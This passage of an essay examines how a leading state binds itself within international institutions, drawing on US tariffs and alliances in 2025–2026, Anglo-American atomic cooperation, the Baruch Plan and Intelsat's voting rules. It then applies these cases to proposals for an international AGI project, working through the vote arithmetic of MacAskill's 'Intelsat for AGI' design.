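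Stone describes the IMF's weak board and strong management as a back channel for American control. The Suez loan looks much like this, although it came half a century before Stone wrote. An American official settled the size of the loan in a meeting with the British, and the board stretched a rule to approve it. A court gives the leader fewer chances for this kind of control, because judges must give legal reasons for their decisions. This helps explain why the Reagan administration left the World Court's proceedings but stayed in the IMF.

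In Stone's account, the trade lasts only if interference does the leader some harm, usually embarrassment, because otherwise it will become routine. If the harm is too great, the leader may leave the organisation, and if the leader interferes too often, the other members will leave. Suppose a weaker state gains 10 from membership in an ordinary year, loses 30 in a year when the leader takes over, and would gain 2 a year outside. It will stay only if the leader takes over in no more than one year in five.

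Stone's account is less flattering to the leader than Ikenberry's *After Victory*, in which the leader gives up some of its freedom to win consent. Stone argues that the leader keeps its freedom for the occasions that matter most to it, and that the others acquiesce because they are better off with the leader in the organisation than outside it. The four cases from 1956 to 2003 fit Stone's account better, though his model also requires emergencies to remain exceptional.

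### Tariffs, Greenland and withdrawals, 2025 to 2026

In President Trump's second term they became much less exceptional. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, including 20 per cent on the European Union and 24 per cent on Japan, under a law meant for national emergencies. He then suspended the higher rates and bargained with each government separately. He imposed tariffs on cars under a different law, which covers national security.

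In the 1990s Japan held out against American threats over cars, with some help from the World Trade Organization. But in July 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports, including cars, and promised $550 billion of investment in the United States. The organization could no longer help much, because its appeals body had stopped hearing cases in 2019, after American administrations blocked the appointment of new judges. The European Union also accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most goods and held back the retaliation it had prepared, partly because it wanted the United States to keep supporting Ukraine.

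These deals resemble what Ikenberry in 2005 called a neo-imperial order, a worldwide hub-and-spoke system in which the United States deals with each client separately. He doubted that such a system could last, partly because it rested on an exaggerated view of American power. The terms that Japan and Europe accepted suggest that it can at least bring the United States large gains for a while.

The dispute over Greenland raised the older fear of American domination. The island is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO, and in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking it by force. On 17 January 2026, after eight European countries had sent small numbers of troops to the island, he threatened them with new tariffs until they agreed to an American purchase. Denmark's prime minister had already warned that an American attack would end NATO. The European Parliament stopped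 work on approving the trade deal, and share prices fell. On 21 January Trump said he would not use force, and he withdrew the tariff threat after meeting NATO's secretary general. It is hard to say how much the allies' resistance and the fall in share prices each contributed to his retreat.

The administration also withdrew the United States from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, with both withdrawals taking effect in January 2026. That month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies. He kept the United States in NATO, but when a reporter asked in June 2025 whether he was committed to Article 5, he said it depended on the definition. At the NATO summit that week, the allies promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national output by 2035, as he had demanded.

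Allied opinion shifted sharply. In Pew's spring 2025 survey, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country and 55 per cent as its most important ally, so many must have given both answers. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found in November 2025 that only 16 per cent of respondents in the EU countries it polled saw the United States as an ally, while 20 per cent saw it as a rival or an enemy. The most common description was "necessary partner", which is closer to acquiescence than to consent.

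European governments have responded by preparing to rely less on the United States. Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing to pay for rearmament, and the EU created a €150 billion loan fund for weapons. In July 2025 Britain and France, whose strategies had diverged after Suez, declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. These preparations are mostly for defense against Russia in case the Americans stay away, so they are good evidence that American promises have lost value but poor evidence that Europe is balancing against the United States.

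### Elections and the value of a promise

Theories of binding often assume that a hegemon will see the benefits of its own order and keep supporting it. Musgrave (2019), in *International Hegemony Meets Domestic Politics*, argues that this overlooks what politicians gain from attacking the order. A party may abandon an international commitment to reward its core supporters or to look different from its rival. This can weaken the order through sudden changes of policy, and by leading other states to expect less from future cooperation and invest less in it. Musgrave thinks the 2016 election illustrated the danger, but that the conditions for it existed long before and would have remained if Trump had lost.

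Ikenberry expected open, divided government to make American policy steadier and easier to predict. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, agrees that democracies have had such advantages but argues that extreme partisanship erodes them. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imaginary crisis. Half imagined Kamala Harris in office and half Donald Trump. People tended to approve of the response when the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same response when the president was from the other party. A president has less reason to fear breaking a promise if supporters will approve either way.

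Myrick also points out that presidents increasingly avoid treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and instead make agreements on their own authority that a successor can easily undo. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one. During the talks, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could reverse any agreement. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although Britain, France and Germany had also signed it and wanted to keep it.

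A small risk at each election adds up over time. In the earlier payoff model, the weaker state would join only if the chance of being exploited was below about 13 per cent. If each new president has a one-in-ten chance of being someone who would exploit the allies, the chance of getting at least one such president in three presidencies is about 27 per cent.

But some American promises are more exposed to party politics than others. Myrick notes that foreign policy divides the American parties less than it divides parties in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and that both American parties still support defence spending. Commitments on trade and climate look weaker than the commitment to maintain strong armed forces, though a president who has strong forces is not obliged to use them for an ally.

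### Hard to kill, but harder to trust

In an interview on 6 February 2026 (Maben, 2026, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*), Ikenberry thought a collapse of the order had become more likely because the second Trump administration was deliberately trying to dismantle it. But he called the order's institutions "very hard to kill". A president can hollow out NATO but needs Congress to leave it, and countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia have their own reasons to keep other organisations going until a later American government wants to rejoin.

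This is a more modest claim than lock-in. The organisations may well survive, but allies joined them partly to restrain the United States and keep it committed, and the organisations can survive without being able to do either. Ikenberry accepts that trust will suffer. Trump's return to office showed other governments that a president like him can come back. After the Iraq War, German opinion of the United States recovered within months of a change of president, but allies who have watched American policy reverse in 2017, 2021 and 2025 have less reason to expect the next reversal to last. The economist Brad DeLong is more pessimistic. In *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, he says he thinks others will no longer trust the United States to follow through, and that a new president in 2029 cannot simply go back to how things were in 2016.

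Ikenberry proposes that Congress take back control over tariffs and security from presidents who govern by executive order. The next president could then offer allied democracies new bargains that combine trade and defence. Two weeks after the interview, the Supreme Court restored part of that control by ruling that the emergency law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. He promptly announced a 10 per cent tariff under the law that Congress had passed after Nixon's surcharge, which limits how long such tariffs can last.

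Stronger congressional control would make promises about tariffs and membership harder to break. But it depends on Congress, which Myrick considers less able to check presidents because it is so divided. It would also do less to secure the promise that matters most to many allies, which is defense against attack. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but a president who stays in can still decide that Article 5 requires very little response to an attack on Estonia.

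## What did the United States do when it alone held an important technology?

Atomic bombs and communications satellites are closer comparisons to AI than tariffs and troop commitments are, because America's partners wanted both technologies and could not soon build them for themselves. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in the early 1960s it was years ahead of its allies in communications satellites. During the war it gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, but it took the veto back in 1948. With satellites, it gave its partners votes and part ownership from the start, and later gave up its own majority.

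### Britain's veto over the bomb

British scientists had shown early in the war that a bomb was feasible, but Britain could not afford to build one while it was fighting. Churchill and Roosevelt therefore agreed to combine their efforts. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised that their governments would never use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project. Because the Americans were paying for most of it, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

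The consent clause restricted the United States more tightly than anything in the later North Atlantic Treaty. In July 1945, Britain consented to the atomic bombing of Japan, but American preparations were almost complete by then, so nobody knows whether a British refusal would have stopped it.

The agreement was also secret, and Congress had not approved it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from about 1953, describes how little cooperation followed. Britain wanted help building reactors to make plutonium. The Americans worried about helping to build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that they would have to register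 a new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks on international control. Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but not on subjects that would benefit Britain.

Talks had already broken down when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The Act stopped the government from sharing secret nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted.

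Britain still had uranium. Under a temporary deal in 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain stockpiled about 3,200 tons that it could not yet use while the American programme ran short. In 1947 two leading senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, learned of the British veto and demanded its removal. Hickenlooper threatened to oppose further aid to Britain if the veto remained.

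In January 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal arrangement called a modus vivendi, which did not need the Senate's approval. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, explained the terms to Congress's atomic energy committee. Britain lost its veto, and the United States would get all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, as well as most of the British stockpile. The British negotiators had arrived with orders not to give up any of that stockpile, but Lovett said the Americans had persuaded them that no part of the Western world would be safe if American bomb production suffered. Britain was also waiting for Marshall aid at the time.

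In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas. Lovett told the committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson admitted that the United States had shared less than Britain wanted, and blamed the 1946 Act.

In November 1950, as Chinese troops drove back American forces in Korea, Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under active consideration. Britain had given up its veto over such use less than three years earlier. Attlee flew to Washington, where Truman privately promised to consult him, but the president's advisers kept the promise out of the public statement, which said only that Truman hoped to keep Attlee informed. Britain got a stronger commitment on the American bombers stationed on its territory. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using the British bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision.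 The United States needed those bases to reach the Soviet Union, so Britain again had something to bargain with.

### Who would go first under the Baruch Plan

While the United States withheld nuclear information from Britain, it offered to put the bomb under international control. In March 1946 officials and scientists produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

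In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority all its knowledge of how to make them, but only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

| Step | What the Soviet Union would do | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the treaty | Give up its veto over punishments | Give up its veto over punishments |
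| Bring uranium and thorium under control | Open its territory and mines to the authority | Do the same, while keeping its bombs |
| Let the authority run dangerous plants | Give up an independent bomb programme | Hand over its plants in stages |
| Have controls and punishments fully working | Rely on the authority for its safety | Stop making bombs, dispose of them and hand over the know-how |

*The order follows Baruch's speech, which left the exact stages for the treaty to fix.*

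The American promise also had conditions. The system of control had to be "adequate", and the United States would act subject to its "constitutional processes", which gave Congress a chance to object. If the United States changed its mind late in the process, it would still have its bombs and would know much more about where Soviet nuclear sites were. Even if it kept its word, its scientists would have bomb-building experience that Soviet scientists lacked.

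Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. The United States would have lost its main advantage over the much larger Soviet army before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building bombs. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Moscow argued that negotiations could not be fair while Washington could use its monopoly to coerce others. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, which protected it in the United Nations, where the United States usually had a majority.

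On 31 December 1946, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

A different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. In the terms of the earlier payoff model, the Soviet Union had a good alternative to joining, because its own bomb programme was well under way and it expected to have a bomb within a few years. Still, the plan gave the Soviet Union little reason to reconsider, because it asked the weaker side to expose itself first and trust that the stronger side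 would follow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use nuclear history to think about AI, finds that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure.

### More sharing after the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. Soviet spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb as part of the British team. His arrest in 1950 set back British hopes of renewed cooperation with the United States. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

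The United States began to share more once others had the technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced what became known as Atoms for Peace, a programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. Congress loosened the secrecy law the next year, and the United States later supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian uses and check that countries did not divert material to weapons.

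Congress did not allow the government to share nuclear weapon designs with allies until 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Even then, an ally had to have already made substantial progress of its own, and only Britain qualified. Britain had been asking for help for twelve years and received it soon after showing that it could develop nuclear weapons on its own.

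Other allies got access to American weapons but no control over them. From the late 1950s, the United States stationed nuclear warheads in Europe for allied aircraft and missiles, and by the late 1960s it had about 7,000 there. American soldiers guarded them, and the allies could not use them unless the president authorized their release. The United States also proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, but dropped the idea in the mid-1960s.

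NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966 instead. West Germany had a permanent seat, and defence ministers could discuss when and how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The group gave the allies a voice opportunity, a chance to influence American plans before a crisis, but none had the kind of veto Britain had held in 1943.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain beyond the alliance. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling the computing power used in AI, describes the treaty and the agency as one of the strongest precedents for enforceable rules. But the treaty did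 not make the United States give up any warheads, and it protected the American position by keeping most other countries from getting the bomb.

The Soviet test was only one reason for this change. Atoms for Peace was partly propaganda, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. The United States later decided to share weapon designs with Britain more because of the shock of the Soviet satellite than because of the bomb test eight years earlier. But once the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States gained less by keeping its secrets from allies and needed them more.

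### How freely did allies give up the bomb?

Jervis gave NATO much of the credit for West Germany's decision to go without nuclear weapons, but other scholars put more weight on American pressure. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that stopping other countries, allies as well as enemies, from getting the bomb was a central aim of American strategy. The United States pursued this aim with security guarantees and treaties, but also with sanctions and threats to abandon allies, and it even considered attacking hostile countries' nuclear sites.

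West Germany's promise in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons applied only to its own territory, and in 1957 and 1958 it discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because American governments made military protection conditional on it. The threat of losing protection works against a country that depends heavily on its protector for defence.

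The pressure is easier to see in Asia. In the mid-1970s American officials warned South Korea that its whole relationship with the United States was at risk if it bought a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been working for the Central Intelligence Agency defected, and the United States then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor.

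France was less dependent on the United States and tested a bomb in 1960 without American approval. In the 1970s the Nixon administration secretly began helping France improve its weapons. As with Britain, the United States softened its policy after its ally had built a bomb on its own.

So allies' lack of nuclear weapons doesn't necessarily show that they consented to American nuclear primacy. South Korea and Taiwan largely acquiesced. West Germany is harder to judge, because Gerzhoy and Jervis could both be right. Threats may have ruled out a German bomb, and the Nuclear Planning Group may have made it easier to live without one.

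### Votes and ownership in Intelsat

The United States handled satellites very differently. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, covers the history of Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The paper recommends Intelsat as one possible model for an international AI project.

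In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a global satellite system as well as a moon landing. The United States was behind in rockets for human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. Kennedy also hoped the system would bring American influence to developing countries.

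If the government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own satellite system. Most of its traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so it had little reason to serve poorer countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three directors appointed by the president, and told it to build a global system with other countries.

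Forethought finds that foreign governments had put no substantial pressure on the United States to include them. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations, where developing countries would have wanted one vote for each state.

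The result was a 1964 treaty, which the British government published as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had a fixed quota, based on forecasts of telephone traffic, that determined its share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share in the joint ownership of the satellites, and its votes. Comsat managed the system for the members.

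Forethought says the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could fall no lower than 50.5 per cent. The treaty lists the American share as 61 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share by the same proportion, so the American share could fall to 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent.

| | Votes at the start | Votes if new members took the full 17% |
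|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

*Calculated from the quotas listed in the 1964 agreement.*

Ordinary matters needed only a majority, so the United States could win any vote on them by itself, provided that other members with a total of at least 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed 12.5 votes on top of the American 61. Even with the 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States needed at least four more from Europe. Britain, with 8.4 votes, could supply these alone, as could France or West Germany, with 6.1 each. Italy and Switzerland could do so together.

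If members could not agree within sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes for some of these matters, such as the choice of satellite and launches during the first phases of the system. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. On those matters, a united Europe could therefore delay the United States for two months, but could stop it only if one of those three countries took Europe's side. The other members could never overrule the United States on an important matter, because together they had only 39 votes.

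Intelsat's growth could also reduce Europe's power to block decisions, even as it reduced the American share. If new members took their full 17 per cent and supported the United States, it could get the 12.5 extra votes it needed without any of the European founders. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

### Satellites shared, rockets withheld

Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and not if the inventions concerned rockets. When competing bids were equal in quality, price and speed, Intelsat was supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in line with their quotas. This mattered to Europeans who wanted to develop their own electronics industries.

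The year after Intelsat was founded, the United States made it harder for its partners to compete with it. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, Bundy (1965) told government departments that President Johnson had approved a policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. Rostow (1967) sent out a revised version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, which allowed the government to refuse technology or launches that would undermine a single global system. Forethought describes the 1965 policy as a ban on launching other countries' communications satellites. The 1967 text is looser than that, because it required officials to judge each request separately.

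The United States offered some help to the European Launcher Development Organization, which was trying to build a rocket. But *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) limited this help because of US satellite policy and because a satellite launcher can also help a country build a long-range missile.

France and West Germany still needed an American rocket to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie. The United States launched it in 1974 but insisted that it be used only for experiments. American control over launches kept Europe dependent for some years, but it also led many Europeans to conclude that they needed a rocket of their own. The first Ariane flew in 1979.

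### How the United States gave up its majority

European governments accepted the 1964 terms partly because the terms were temporary. The interim agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent terms by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would help the Europeans get a better deal.

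The interim terms, however, would remain in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States could have prolonged its majority by refusing to agree to a replacement. American negotiators tried to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. According to a document from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the United States wanted a world monopoly for Intelsat, while most European countries and Japan wanted to keep the right to build regional systems.

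The conference opened in February 1969, the members agreed on the text in May 1971, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. Under these terms, Comsat would lose its role as manager by 1979, and members could set up regional systems after consulting Intelsat. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also created an assembly in which every state had one vote, though a smaller board ran the system.

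No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much it used the satellites. According to JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the voting rules, an important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors (the board's members), or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but to reach one it needed almost 27 per cent more from at least three other governors. To be sure of stopping a decision by either route, it needed three other governors on its side.

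The United States kept its veto in the International Monetary Fund as its share of the votes fell, but in Intelsat it gave up both its majority and its guaranteed veto. Intelsat is one of the clearest cases of a leading state accepting less power on a timetable it had agreed to in advance.

But Intelsat was almost the reverse of the bargain Ikenberry describes, because the United States took most of its influence early and gave it up later. According to Forethought, the United States most wanted control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellites in high orbits that stay above the same point on the ground. These satellites suited developing countries better than AT&T's design because they needed simpler ground stations. Once Intelsat had made that choice, American influence over the organization mattered less.

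The United States also had less to lose than the voting figures imply. American companies had won most of the contracts, and Comsat kept managing the system during the transition. Refusing a settlement would have been risky, because any member could leave on three months' notice and the Europeans were learning to build satellites. The United States could leave on the same notice, but it could not simply take the satellites, which it owned jointly with the other members.

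Intelsat met its main goals. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. More than a hundred countries had joined by the late 1970s. The Soviet Union set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellites and undersea cables eventually took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

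### Why share satellites and not the bomb?

The most obvious difference is military, since a partner could destroy a city with the bomb but do little harm with a share in a telephone satellite. The same difference appears within each technology. The United States shared civilian reactors from the 1950s but kept control of its warheads in Europe, and it shared satellites but withheld rockets. It also kept a separate satellite system for its armed forces and encouraged selected allies to use that system rather than build their own.

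The United States also had a commercial interest in withholding rockets, because doing so protected Intelsat from competition. But the Johnson administration gave the spread of missiles as a separate reason for limiting help to Europe's rocket programme, so the military concern was not just an excuse.

The United States also needed its partners more for satellites. A satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end, and foreign governments controlled where companies could build these stations. The United States needed other countries to set aside radio frequencies for satellites too, through an international body in which each country had one vote. Sharing was also part of the purpose, since a system that the United States imposed on everyone would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union.

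The United States needed uranium and bases for the bomb. It bargained with Britain over both, but uranium gave Britain less leverage once the Americans had found more at home.

It is harder to tell how much the chance that others would catch up affected American decisions to share. Americans expected to lose their lead in both the atomic bomb and satellites but shared only the satellites, although a short lead might give a country reason to share its technology while others will still offer something in return. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, guessed up to twenty.

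The prospect of losing a lead favours sharing a technology mainly when the military advantage is small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing now brings cooperation worth 20, and secrecy is worth 5 for each year the lead lasts. The leader should share if it expects a three-year lead, which makes secrecy worth 15, but not if it expects a ten-year lead, which makes secrecy worth 50. If the technology is a decisive weapon and secrecy is worth 20 a year, the leader should keep it secret even for a two-year lead, because secrecy is then worth 40.

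A leader may also overestimate how long its secrets will last. The philosopher Toby Ord draws this lesson from the Soviet bomb, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. He thinks even an AI project as secure as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving rival teams close behind.

Civilian and military uses could be much harder to separate with AI than with satellites. Intelsat could give its members telephone service without giving them rockets. Forethought expects very advanced AI to be useful for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons research as well as ordinary business, and warns that this might make the United States less willing to share it.

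## What would a bound AI leader look like?

No international organisation runs a leading AI project today. Several writers have described how one might, or other ways a country ahead in AI could reassure the rest. Most propose that the leader share the benefits of its AI. Fewer propose that it also give up some control, which binding requires.

### From a single winner to a coalition of democracies

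In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if one project built AI far smarter than humans well before anyone else. He thought the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could be a democracy or a tyranny. Bostrom noted that the United States had not used its atomic monopoly to take over the world, but he expected a superintelligent AI to have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that hold human governments back.

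Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed sharing the lead with allies. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running a project to build superintelligence. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies would join in building it. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get its peaceful benefits and an American promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military value.

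Aschenbrenner suggested that the inner alliance might look like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, with the allies providing "helpful checks and balances". That agreement is a poor model, because Britain lost its veto over the bomb within five years. Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to his essays, argued for sharing the benefits of the most capable AI and some of the power over it. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed by May 2026.

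Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar alliance in October 2024 and called it an "entente". As *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* summarises it, democracies would seek a clear lead in AI by building quickly, controlling the supply chain and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from authoritarian governments. They would also offer some of the benefits of AI to autocracies that stopped competing with them. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and bad for American security. He thinks nobody knows how to control the resulting AI, so it would be dangerous whoever built it first.

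In June 2026, Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, defend one another against hostile AI, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. He wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear. But each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so no other member could make the United States keep these commitments.

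In the earlier payoff model, Amodei's coalition raises the benefit of joining and lowers the value of staying out, but does little to reduce the chance that the leader will later exploit its partners. A country might join and still expect to lose by it. Current Affairs, an American magazine, objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies even though the United States had just invaded another country. After the dispute over Greenland, Denmark would have reason to ask what the coalition could do to restrain its strongest member.

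Amodei's later proposals mostly restrain companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and for democracies to agree limits on the rate of progress and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined American legislation. By then, a White House accord with the industry had recommended similar evaluators, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the administration's terms to the companies as "police yourselves". Evaluators could help allied governments if they also reported to them, but this would not give those governments any say over how the American government used the AI.

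### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, who had earlier co-written the history of Intelsat, used it to draw up a detailed design for an organisation he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The design appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts can.

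In MacAskill's proposal, the leader would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

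| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Other countries and companies, by purchase | 23% | Countries only |

*Shares from Forethought's proposal.*

The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

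A country could be in good standing without joining if it stayed below the threshold and did not attack members. It would receive some of the profits, access to certain models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with everyone else.

Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and half by population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get roughly 1 per cent. A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment to sit on the board, so India would be borderline even if its free shares counted as investment. MacAskill concedes that the design is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the United States would not accept less influence.

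### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what values and limits it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model, and whether to release it for others to run. These need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block any of them.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need 14.7 percentage points from others to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15 between them, so they could supply the votes only if they all agreed. This would give the partners a real check on American power. However, companies can buy equity but can't vote, so the total number of votes depends on who owns the remaining equity.

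| Equity that carries votes | Total | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Neither the 10% nor the 23% | 67 | 77.6% |

*Calculated from Forethought's proposed shares.*

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could pass major decisions by itself. This is unlikely if the 10 per cent carries full votes, because companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points. But the draft treaty seems to reserve influence for members, so the 10 per cent might carry few votes or none. If it carried none, companies would need to buy only 12 points.

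The same problem could arise at the start without any company buying shares. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, and if unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would begin with more than two-thirds of the votes. It could then choose the company that builds the AI and decide what the AI is trained to do, just as it made the important early decisions about satellites in Intelsat.

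In his summary of the plan, MacAskill adds the safeguard that major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need five partners, so any four of the other eight could block it. If the United States had over two-thirds of the votes, this consent requirement would be the only remaining check on it.

The draft treaty in the appendix lacks that safeguard. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments, so an American government with 52 of 77 votes could rewrite the treaty on its own. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It is easy to fix, for example with Intelsat's 1964 rule that important matters needed votes beyond the American ones.

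Even with that repair, the partners would have less power than America's partners had in Intelsat, where the other founders started with 39 per cent of the votes. The AI partners could stop the United States from deploying a model but could not make it deploy one they needed. The draft also treats enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself, as it can in the Security Council.

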